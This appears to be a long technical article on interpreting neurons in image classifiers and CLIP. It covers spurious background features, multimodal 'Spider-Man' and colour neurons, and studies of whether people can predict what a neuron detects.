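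They thought the pattern from the wrong class was present in 71 per cent of the photographs, and that it matched the photograph better than the pattern from the correct class in 60 per cent. When the researchers substituted a random neuron for the one behind the error, the figures were 17 and 11 per cent.

So the neuron had usually responded to something that people could also see, and the mistake was in how the network used that evidence. The pattern isn't always a spurious feature, because it can belong to the object, as in one error that involved maracas with red tips. Removing one neuron may correct an error only because the scores of the two classes were close.

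Other experiments focused more on surroundings. Participants looked at photographs from two classes that activated the same neuron, described what the photographs had in common, and judged whether that shared feature was part of each object. Using two classes helps because photographs of a single class share many things that have nothing to do with the neuron. The researchers then edited pictures to include the patterns participants had named. Adding a chain-link fence changed the sparse network's output to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel".

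### Tracing a watermark to a neuron

A network can learn to associate a watermark with a class, just as it can a fence, even though the watermark isn't part of the scene. Suppose many of the training photographs for "Granny Smith", ImageNet's class for a green apple, had the same watermark. A researcher could test for this association by pasting the watermark onto photographs of other things and checking whether the Granny Smith logit rises.

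If pasting in the watermark raises the logit, the network uses the watermark, but the result doesn't identify a neuron. That requires comparing each neuron's contribution to the logit before and after the paste. If the logit rises by 3.0 and one neuron accounts for 2.4 of that, we can reasonably call it a watermark neuron. Holding its activation fixed while pasting the watermark again should then prevent most of the rise. But if 200 neurons contribute 0.015 each, the logit also rises by 3.0 and no single neuron is responsible.

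Coloured patches beside skin lesions have influenced a network's answers. When Hesse and colleagues extended an existing penalty on that influence, errors fell, which shows that the network had used the patches but not which neurons were involved. The evidence about sand is more specific because it begins with neuron 870.

### Is it wrong to use the background?

People use context too, and within ImageNet it is often good evidence. Suppose sand appears in 80 per cent of photographs of fiddler crabs but only 20 per cent of photographs of rock crabs. If a network detects a crab but can't distinguish between the two kinds, sand should raise the odds of "fiddler crab" over "rock crab" by a factor of four.

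Sand alone should be much weaker evidence. If it appears in 2 per cent of photographs of everything else, it multiplies the odds of "fiddler crab" by 40. With 1,000 equally likely classes, that raises the probability from 0.1 per cent to only about 4 per cent. A network that assigns a high probability to "fiddler crab" when shown an empty beach therefore gives sand more weight than its frequency justifies.

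One objection to the test with bird feeders is that none of the 1,000 classes is correct for a feeder, so "hummingbird" may be the most sensible option. The AUC partly deals with this, since a network can divide its probability among many classes instead of assigning a high probability to one. The objection doesn't apply to the bees and fountains, which have their own classes.

Using an object's surroundings sometimes improves accuracy on ImageNet. Networks usually receive a cropped version of each test photograph, and for classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the crop often leaves out the object. A network can then get the right answer only from the rest of the scene. For this reason, Neuhaus and colleagues consider part of the ResNet-50's drop in accuracy after their correction to be no real loss.

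### Do ordinary networks have the same neurons?

Most of these features came from adversarially trained networks, which few people use in practice because they are less accurate. The ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues studied correctly classified 57 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 87 per cent for VOLO-D5.

Ordinary networks also rely on an object's surroundings. Noise on the water reduced one ordinary network's accuracy on drakes, and ordinary networks mistook feeders for hummingbirds. The effect seems weaker in these networks, since their AUCs are higher. But the researchers ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated components of the ResNet-50, which puts the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage in this comparison.

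These results don't show that an ordinary network has a sand neuron like 870, since it could spread the same information over many neurons. To apply their correction to other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues had to find, for each spurious feature, the combination of neurons that varied most closely with the original component. Removing that combination's positive contribution raised VOLO-D5's AUC by 0.025, so it did contain some of the spurious evidence. But the ResNet-50 gained 0.133, which suggests that much of the evidence in VOLO-D5 lay elsewhere.

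At least one other classifier has sand neurons. Augustin and colleagues generated images for neurons in an SE-ResNet, a larger relative of ResNet-50 that was trained differently. Neuron 292 seems to respond to piles of reddish sand and neuron 424 to larger chunks of it. Other neurons distinguish yellow leaves on the ground from withered leaves and from green leaves on bushes. One could easily check whether either sand neuron supports "fiddler crab" from its outgoing weights, but the paper doesn't report them.

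## Spider-Man and the colour yellow: neurons that respond to a thing and to its written name

Neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of a network called CLIP responds to spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes this neuron and many others like it, including one that responds to yellow things and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A shared shape or texture can't explain these groupings, as it could for a sombrero and a satellite dish, because the word "banana" looks nothing like a banana.

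### Learning from captions

CLIP, which earlier sections mentioned as a tool for labelling the neurons of other networks, consists of one network for images and another for text. Both turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) reports that CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. Training makes the list for a picture similar to the list for its own caption, as measured by cosine similarity, and different from the lists for other captions. Unlike an ordinary classifier, CLIP has no fixed set of classes. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a spider" for each possible class, and the answer is the class whose sentence has the list most similar to the photograph's.

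Goh and colleagues worked mainly with a mid-sized version whose image network is an enlarged ResNet-50. When they write that a neuron responds to a word, they mean that the image network received a picture of the word and the text network wasn't involved.

### A spider, a costume and a word

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh first noticed neuron 244 while looking at top images, the images that activate a neuron most. The researchers first examined each neuron using its top images, feature visualization and a test with English words. For the test, they turned the words into pictures, ran them through the image network and listed those that activated the neuron most. The test is useful because a comic-book cover usually shows both the hero and his name, so top images alone can't show whether a neuron responds to the hero, the name or both.

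Goh and colleagues compare the neuron with a general person detector in InceptionV1:

| Kind of image | Neuron 244 of CLIP | Neuron 483 of InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Spiders, Spider-Man in costume | Faces |
| Drawings | Spider-Man comics, spider icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "spider" and some others | No significant response |

The Spider-Man neuron also responds to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. Many of them have neither a spider on their costume nor "spider" in their name, so the word "spider" doesn't explain everything the neuron responds to. Goh and colleagues think of such neurons as detecting a topic, meaning a set of things that tend to be mentioned in the same texts. For instance, a neuron for mornings also responds weakly to pictures of breakfast.

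Spelling seems to matter for some neurons. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The researchers call these neurons "conjoined". They suggest that the concepts overlap superficially at first, for example in a few shared letters, and that the neuron then comes to respond to photographs and drawings of each concept, but they haven't ruled out coincidence. A photograph of a spider monkey would be a good test of neuron 244, because the animal has "spider" in its name but is unrelated to spiders or Spider-Man.

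### Choosing which side of a neuron to visualize

The diversity term used for the ball neuron produces varied images of what triggers a neuron, but researchers can't choose which triggers appear. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a theme such as text, faces or logos.

They collect images of the theme and train a simple classifier to distinguish them from other images, using the activations of an earlier layer. This gives a weight for each earlier neuron. They then look for the image $x$ that maximises

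$$f(g(x)) + w^\top\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations in the earlier layer, $f$ turns them into the neuron's activation, and $w$ is the list of theme weights. The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how quickly the neuron's activation changes with each earlier activation. The product in brackets gives each earlier neuron's contribution, which Dreyer and colleagues also used to sort a neuron's top images by what caused it to respond.

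The contributions matter because an image can contain plenty of text that has nothing to do with the neuron. Suppose the theme is text and the earlier layer has three neurons:

| Invented earlier neuron | Activation | Rate | Contribution | Theme weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of "spider" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Red and blue costume | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Rows of small print | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

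If the theme term used the activations directly, small print would improve the score even though neuron 244 doesn't respond to it. With contributions, the letters of "spider" improve the score but small print doesn't. Goh and colleagues found that contributions produced far better pictures, and they believe this filtering is the reason.

The theme term favours letters for every neuron, so the presence of letters in the finished picture proves little. The words they spell are better evidence. For a neuron that responds to surprised faces, the method produced words expressing shock. An early visualization of a neuron for South Africa contained the word "Imbewu". The researchers then learned that this was the title of a South African television drama.

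### Labelling images at every level of activation

For a few neurons, the researchers studied weaker responses as well as the strongest ones. They divided the range from the lowest to the highest activation into equal parts and sampled the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. If 45 of 50 images in one part show the same politician, the estimated probability of that category at that activation level is 0.9.

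They did this for neurons that respond to Donald Trump, to mental illness and to part of Africa, but not for the spider or yellow neurons. For the Trump neuron, they labelled about 650 images. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to him. People he had worked closely with, such as Mike Pence, activated it less.

Flags and country names activated the African neuron most strongly, but its moderate activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. A researcher who looked only at the top images would have missed this, just as they would have missed the dogs that activated the ResNet-50 neuron for snow. Nobody has published a check of neuron 244's moderate activations, so they could also include responses to something unexpected.

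Even the full range of a neuron's activations can hide the images it fails to respond to. If thousands of pictures of Trump failed to activate his neuron, they would lie near zero and be hard to find among millions of other images. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this and also worked in the opposite direction, searching the internet for photographs of particular people giving speeches and measuring how each person's photographs affected the neuron.

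### Three neurons per class

To see how such neurons combine, Goh and colleagues fitted a sparse linear probe that predicts ImageNet classes from CLIP's neurons. The probe gives most neurons a weight of zero, like the sparse final layer that Wong and colleagues fitted to an ordinary ResNet-50. It used only three neurons per class on average, while Wong and colleagues' layer used 20 to 30. The correct class was among the probe's five highest-scoring classes for 56.4 per cent of photographs, which is low for a classifier but surprisingly high for so few neurons.

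Many of the neurons each support a group of related classes. A bird neuron supports "magpie", "albatross" and "bald eagle", and a neuron for underwater scenes supports several water-related classes. The bird neuron does little to distinguish a magpie from an albatross, so the classifier relies on the one or two other neurons that support each class.

OpenAI gives the example of neuron 1330, the "finance neuron", which responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe's score for "piggy bank" is twice this neuron's activation plus the activation of a neuron for toys. A piggy bank with activations of 3 and 2 scores 8, and a teddy bear with activations of 0 and 4 scores 4. A photograph of a dog with "$$$" written across it could have activations of 4 and 0, and so also score 8. Written text in a picture can therefore change the classification.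 In a test with a different probe, which had classified 74.2 per cent of photographs correctly, adding dollar signs to 1,000 photographs made "piggy bank" the first choice for 36.4 per cent of them.

### Yellow as a colour and as a word

The invented tennis-ball neuron responded to lemons because of their colour and shape. CLIP's yellow neuron also responds to the written word "lemon", which has neither the colour nor the shape of the fruit. Colour is convenient for experiments because a researcher can vary a word and the colour of its letters independently.

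Arias and colleagues did this with 495,000 images. Each showed the name of one colour, printed in a second colour on a background of a third. For every neuron in CLIP's image network, they took the images that activated it most and calculated how much of the total activation came from images with a given colour label:

$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,c} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation for image $j$, and the sum in the numerator includes only images with label $c$. If the top images have activations of 9, 8 and 3, and the first two show the word "yellow", the share for that word is 17/20, or 0.85. Arias and colleagues called a neuron multimodal if it had high shares for a colour's name, for letters in that colour and for backgrounds in that colour.

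Some neurons responded both to a thing and to its written name. Most of them were in shallower layers, which was new because earlier work had found such multimodal neurons only in deep layers. Neurons for one colour word became more common towards the output.

In each image, the colour named by the word, the colour of the letters and the colour of the background are all different. The three shares for yellow therefore can't add up to more than 1, and a neuron that responds equally to all three can score at most a third on each. A third is still well above the 1 in 11 expected by chance, but the paper doesn't discuss this limit or give a cut-off for "high". The only words in the images were names of colours, so the test can't show whether any of these neurons responds to the word "banana".

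In the same images, the words name one colour but are printed in another, on a white background. When Arias and colleagues asked CLIP for the colour of the letters, it gave the colour named by the word 81 per cent of the time and the actual colour 17 per cent of the time. This result is for the whole network, so it doesn't show whether the yellow neuron responds more strongly to the word or to the colour.

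### What captions explain

A photograph of an actor in costume, a page from a comic and a poster with only a title may all have "Spider-Man" in their captions. Training moves the lists for all three pictures towards similar text, so a neuron that responds to all three helps reduce the error. ImageNet training rewards a network for distinguishing one species of spider from another, but not for connecting spiders with comics.

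Goh and colleagues make a similar argument, starting from the text network. Networks trained on language usually learn features for topics. For the outputs of CLIP's text and image networks to agree, either the text network must lose those features or the image network must develop visual versions of them.

*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) reports that a later study, by Ghiasi and colleagues in 2022, found other CLIP features that group images by meaning. These included features for death and music whose images had no visual similarity.

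The evidence that captions are the cause is good but indirect. Goh and colleagues found features that seemed similar in an earlier version of CLIP, which learned to predict the words of the caption instead of matching whole captions to images, so the matching task doesn't appear to be essential. But InceptionV1 differs from CLIP in its training pictures as well as its training task, and ImageNet, on which it was trained, has few comics or posters. A better test would be to train the same image network on CLIP's pictures without their captions.

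Captions also don't explain why one neuron should represent a whole topic. CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. Yet OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron, and no obvious combination of "California" and "city" neurons that represented the city, so the information must be spread out in some other way.

### Human concept cells

The 2021 study took its framing from neuroscience. In 2005, researchers using electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients reported neurons that responded to particular people. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes one that responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Another responded to photographs and drawings of Halle Berry, and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call these neurons concept cells.

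CLIP's neurons also resemble human ones in responding to associated things. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. CLIP has no Aniston neuron, but its neuron for *Friends* responds to Aniston.

Even among selective human neurons, many respond to a picture of something but not to its written name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 (27 per cent) also responded to the written name.

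Human neurons' responses also depend on what the person is doing. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues recorded 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures (*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, 2021). Thirty-three of them responded to a picture that did not normally activate them when the task was to compare it with the neuron's preferred concept. CLIP's image network receives only the picture, so it always produces the same activations for it. Concept cells are also thought to support memory, and *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes groups of them that a picture or name can activate as a whole.

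In *What do neurons really want?*, Kreiman (2019), who worked on the 2005 study, trained a small network on six classes of photograph. He argues that responding to one category more than others doesn't show any grasp of meaning. A system that grasps meaning, he says, should be able to tell that a tennis ball has more to do with a racquet than with a lemon, although it looks more like the lemon. Feucht and Bau cite his chapter in their course notes, where Feucht calls the comparison between CLIP and the brain "a little bit weird", because CLIP's training requires it to link images with meanings.

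Kreiman's objection applies more to neurons that respond to photographs than to the spider neuron. Caption training directly encourages a network to respond to both a spider and its name, whereas training only to sort photographs does not. The spider neuron's resemblance to human neurons therefore doesn't show that the two arise in the same way.

### One neuron, several directions

A name such as "spider" describes what activates a neuron, but it may not describe what the neuron adds to CLIP's output, because CLIP's ResNets use attention heads. Each head takes a weighted average of each neuron's grid of activations, with weights that depend on the image, whereas an ordinary ResNet takes a simple average. The network adds the heads' results to get the list of numbers that it compares with text.

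Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, separated each neuron's contribution into one part per head. In simplified notation, the part for neuron $n$ and head $h$ is

$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\, z_i^n(I)\Big)\,W^{n,h}$$

where $z_i^n(I)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ of image $I$, $a_i^h(I)$ is the weight the head gives that position, and $W^{n,h}$ is a fixed list of numbers. This list is a direction in the space that images and text share, so one can compare it with the list for a word.

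To test whether one direction is enough, they took each neuron's 50 largest contributions from a set of 1,000 images and found the main direction along which they varied. They then replaced every contribution with its average plus some amount of that direction and measured how well CLIP classified ImageNet photographs. They did the same for neuron-head pairs, in two versions of CLIP larger than the one with the spider neuron:

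| What replaces the contributions | Accuracy, RN50x16 | Accuracy, RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

The perfect result for pairs is expected, because the sum in the formula is a single number and a pair's contribution therefore always lies along $W^{n,h}$. The loss of 3.8 points for whole neurons in the smaller network is more informative. One direction per neuron preserves most of the accuracy but leaves out something that affects it.

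A neuron's direction can change because the balance between heads changes. Suppose one head has the direction (1, 0) for a neuron and another has (0, 1). If the heads' sums are 3 and 1 for one image, the neuron contributes (3, 1). If the sums are 1 and 3 for another image, the neuron contributes (1, 3). This second direction may be close to a different word, even though the neuron's activation could be the same for both images.

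Naming the pairs instead is more precise, but a name can still miss part of what the images show. Bu and Gandelsman describe neuron 624, which responds to butterflies. When they approximated its main direction as a sum of words, "wings", "butterfly" and "kite" had the largest weights. For this neuron's pair with head 21, "butterfly" had by far the largest weight, but the images with the largest contributions mostly showed butterflies on clothing. The pair's direction was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

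The two names may differ because they describe different parts of the formula. The top images depend on the sum, which is large when the head gives weight to the places where the neuron is active, so "butterfly clothing" may describe when the pair contributes. "Butterfly" may instead describe the direction the pair contributes, which is the same for every image.

A neuron can have several meanings even when a single direction captures most of its effect. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied a vision-transformer version of CLIP and found that one direction could approximate what each neuron contributes through later attention layers, with almost no loss of accuracy. Many of the neurons were still polysemantic, combining unrelated concepts such as ships and cars. Bu and Gandelsman also found polysemantic neuron-head pairs.

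In their 2021 study, Goh and colleagues left the heads out when they calculated how each neuron affects the match with a sentence. They ignored differences between positions in the image, which gives every neuron one fixed effect. They checked some of the results by raising a neuron's activation on a blank image and confirming that the match with the expected emotion word improved. But all positions in a blank image are nearly alike, so the simplification works best there. A photograph of Spider-Man beside his name would be a harder test, because some heads could give more weight to the costume and others to the letters.

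## Can people tell what a neuron detects, and do readable neurons matter?

Most of the interpretations described so far came from researchers who looked at a neuron's images and named what those images had in common. A correct name should help people predict how the neuron responds to new photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can make such predictions for neurons in many layers of InceptionV1.

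### Choosing between two photographs

In each trial, the participant saw nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range. The participant chose the photograph they thought activated the neuron more, rated their confidence, and then found out whether they were right. Someone guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time.

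Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 92 per cent of the time with natural photographs as examples and 82 per cent with feature visualizations. Without examples they were close to chance, so they couldn't work out the answer from the two new photographs alone.

These percentages are easy to overrate, because half of all guesses are right. If someone knows the answer in a fraction $q$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is

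$$A = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 2A - 1$$

An accuracy of 92 per cent therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 84 per cent of trials, and an accuracy of 82 per cent corresponds to knowing it in 64 per cent.

In a second experiment, with 23 people, the scores were 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with visualizations. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weak ones, the scores fell to 73 and about 65 per cent. Experts in neural networks did no better than other people.

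One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage as examples, because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that both methods are meant to explain how neurons respond to natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for making predictions. But the task doesn't test the main strength of visualizations, which is separating things that usually appear together. If every top image contains a dog and a tennis ball, a participant who looks only for the ball will usually be right, even if the neuron responds only to the dog.

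The experiment also provides some evidence about whether published examples are typical. Some of the neurons came from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, whose authors had picked them as easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen neurons, but the difference could have been due to chance. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest real difference.

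The images for neurons that people found easy tended to show clear shapes or parts of objects. For the difficult neurons, Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants chose correctly and didn't know how they had done it. So people may be able to choose correctly without knowing what the neuron detects.

### Nine networks and harder choices

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tests whether neurons in larger networks are easier to interpret. They might be, since a network with more neurons has less need to make them share features. The researchers repeated the task with 767 neurons from nine networks. The smallest network, InceptionV1, had 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some of the networks were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on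 400 million captioned pictures.

The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online workers, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their checks for attention and quality. With natural photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks weren't statistically significant. None of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1. Photographs helped people more than visualizations did for every network the researchers tested with both.

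These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the new photographs are among those in ImageNet that activate the neuron most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same examples but also tried less extreme new photographs, such as those at the 99th or 95th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even with the smallest change. With visualizations as examples, it fell close to chance.

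The drop in accuracy on the harder version is a fair measure of how little a neuron's top images reveal about the rest of its range, but it doesn't show that the neuron is impossible to understand. A neuron might respond most strongly to one thing and less strongly to another, in which case the examples would be no help. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations form a single smooth peak rather than several separate ones, but a single peak can still contain different kinds of image. Neuron 136 of ResNet-50, for example, responds most strongly to snow scenes and at lower levels to dogs, and the two overlap. Participants who had seen only snow would have no reason to choose a dog.

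### Guessing "dog" without knowing what the neuron detects

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), found a more basic problem with the task. If the strong and weak examples belong to different categories, a person can choose correctly by category alone.

Suppose a neuron responds to floppy ears. Its strong examples are images of spaniels and beagles, and its weak examples are the images that activate it least, such as those of lorries and bowls. The table compares this trial with one in which every image shows a dog.

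| Trial | Strong examples | Weak examples | New photographs | Result of choosing "the dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Spaniels, beagles | Lorries, bowls | Basset hound, lorry | Correct |
| Controlled | Spaniels, beagles | Huskies, other dogs with pointed ears | Basset hound, husky | No help, so 50% |

In the original trial, the participant correctly picks the basset hound, but they would also be right if they thought the neuron detected fur, snouts, or dogs in general. Only the controlled trial requires them to notice the ears.

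A participant can even choose the right photograph by elimination. In one trial that Colin and colleagues illustrate, the weak examples clearly show that the neuron doesn't detect monkeys. That is enough to choose correctly, though it is hard to say what the strong examples have in common.

The confound could account for much of the earlier scores. By the formula for guessing, someone who recognises the right category in 58 per cent of the trials and guesses in the rest would score 79 per cent, about the score in these studies, without identifying any neuron's concept. This is the worst case, and nobody knows how close the real participants came to it.

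To reduce the problem, Colin and colleagues looked up the ImageNet labels of the strong examples. They then looked for nine photographs with the same labels among the 400 that activated the neuron least. If there weren't enough, they used a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy to move to broader categories, for instance from "beagle" to "hound" and then to "dog". After at most four rounds, they had matched the examples for all but one neuron.

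They concede that the control only partly works. A broader category can leave obvious differences between the two sets of examples. If a neuron responds to fish scales, few fish appear among the photographs that activate it least, because nearly all fish have scales.

### Comparing neurons with learned directions

Colin and colleagues used both versions of the task to compare neurons with directions, the patterns of activation across many neurons that methods such as sparse autoencoders try to find. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. The researchers report 16,835 responses, which is exactly 35 for each person recruited, so the total seems to include responses from people who failed the checks. If so, the results are based on about 13,700 responses.

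They chose 80 neurons from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer. They put these in a table $\mathbf{A}$, with a row for each record and a column for each neuron, and approximated it as

$$\mathbf{A} \approx \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{D}^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{Z} \ge 0,\; \mathbf{D} \ge 0$$

Each of the ten columns of $\mathbf{D}$ is a direction, and $\mathbf{Z}$ gives the strength of each direction in each record. Because no entry can be negative, the method can only add directions together, which suits activations that are never negative. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. Each participant saw examples for either neurons or directions.

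| Experiment | Network | Control for category | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments. In ResNet-50, the lead for directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points with the control. The score for neurons fell by only 2.6 points, which suggests that category alone doesn't explain most of the original score, but the control was imperfect, so this isn't conclusive. These changes are also uncertain because each experiment used different people and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

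The selection of directions probably helped them. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, one of the ten directions may capture only the cats, and its top images will look more alike than the neuron's. The method is meant to do this, but the chosen direction then describes only part of what the neuron responds to. A complete account of the neuron would also need the other directions, which participants never saw.

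Colin and colleagues also checked whether directions were easier to recognise because they were unimportant to the network. They estimated how sensitive the class score was to each direction and neuron. Directions mattered about as much as neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG16.

People did better with directions from deeper layers. The same trend for neurons was weaker and not statistically significant. The disadvantage of looking at single neurons rather than directions therefore seems greatest in late layers.

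The two networks also came out differently depending on what people were shown. With neurons, ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same, but with directions ResNet-50 was ahead by 3.6 points. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50, because its directions are spread over more neurons. They measured the spread of a direction $\mathbf{d}$ in a layer of $p$ neurons as

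$$H(\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_1/\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries and $\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a layer of four neurons, a direction that uses only one neuron, (1, 0, 0, 0), scores 1. A direction that uses two equally, (1, 1, 0, 0), scores 0.59, and one that uses all four equally scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a statistically clear but small difference. Neither a spread-out direction nor a polysemantic neuron is proof of superposition.

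### Replacing the human judges

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 neurons in InceptionV1 with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) avoids this cost by replacing the participants with DreamSim, a program that scores how similar two images look, adjusted by its developers to match people's judgements.

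For each new photograph $q$, their method calculates its average similarity to the strong examples and subtracts its average similarity to the weak ones. Calling this difference $\Delta(q)$, and the strongly and weakly activating photographs $q^+$ and $q^-$, they estimate the probability of a correct choice as

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials for the same neuron. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.16 so that the scores would have roughly the same range as people's. But multiplying by 0.16 could never give a score above 0.66, since the difference of similarities can't exceed 4, and the published scores are much higher. Presumably they divide by 0.16 instead.

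For example, suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, so its difference is 0.3. The other photograph has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, so its difference is −0.1. The gap between them is 0.4, and dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 0.92.

The scores agree well with people's accuracy. The correlation was 0.80 across the neurons from the nine-network study and 0.98 across the networks' averages. The researchers estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82 for individual neurons, because about 30 people judged each one, which leaves some chance variation in the human scores.

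They also tested the score on neurons that people hadn't yet judged. In InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring neurons, then gave the usual task to 236 people. Participants did best on the high-scoring neurons and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen neurons in between. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation, because the predictions came before the results.

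DreamSim compares the overall appearance of images and has no information about the neuron's concept. If it can predict people's accuracy almost as well as the data allow, people too may be matching images by general resemblance rather than by identifying the concept. The category confound would also affect the DreamSim score, since a basset hound looks more like a spaniel than a lorry does, whatever the neuron responds to.

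Zimmermann and colleagues used the automatic score to compare more than 70 million neurons from 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest, which supports the suspicion that its neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). The networks differed mainly in their least interpretable neurons, while their most interpretable ones scored about equally well.

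Scores rose with depth over most of the network, then fell in the last tenth. This fall resembles the loss of recognisable pictures between layers 5a and 5b of InceptionV1, but the comparison is loose because the scores are averages over many network designs.

In one network they followed through training, the average score peaked after the first pass through the photographs and then fell as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

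They found no systematic difference between neurons and the directions from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, whereas Colin and colleagues found a clear advantage for directions. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different methods to find directions, and Colin and colleagues chose one prominent direction to match each neuron. It would help to run the automatic score on the directions that people found easier.

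Other measures try to capture more than whether a neuron is easy to read. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts the example images into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then uses these to score four properties: polysemanticity, how clear the common theme is, how similar concepts are to each other, and how redundant a set of concepts is. It includes user studies to check such measures against people's judgements.

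### Do visualizations take the same route as photographs?

Even if visualizations help people predict a neuron's response, the network may process visualizations differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on the class neurons of InceptionV1, because what each neuron in the output layer should detect is known. If a visualization for "cat" works by showing the network cat-like features, it should activate the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats.

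They compared the activations of each layer for pairs of images, using a correlation $\rho$ between the rankings of the neurons. They then rescaled the result so that 0 and 1 have a clear meaning:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{visualization}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{visualization}}$ is the correlation between a class's visualization and photographs of that class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{different}}$ is the correlation between photographs of different classes. For example, if these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the similarity would be (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1.

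The similarity was roughly zero throughout the first two thirds of the network, where activations for a cat visualization were no closer to those for cat photographs than to those for pizza photographs. It rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

I think this conclusion is too strong. The correlation gives equal weight to every neuron in a layer, including the many that have little to do with cats. A visualization usually has unnatural colours and repeats the same pattern across the whole image, so it may activate the neurons for whiskers and eyes as a photograph would, but activate most of the others differently. Repeating the comparison with only the neurons that contribute to the "cat" score would show whether the visualization and the photograph produce that score by the same route. The result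 is still a good reason not to assume that they do.

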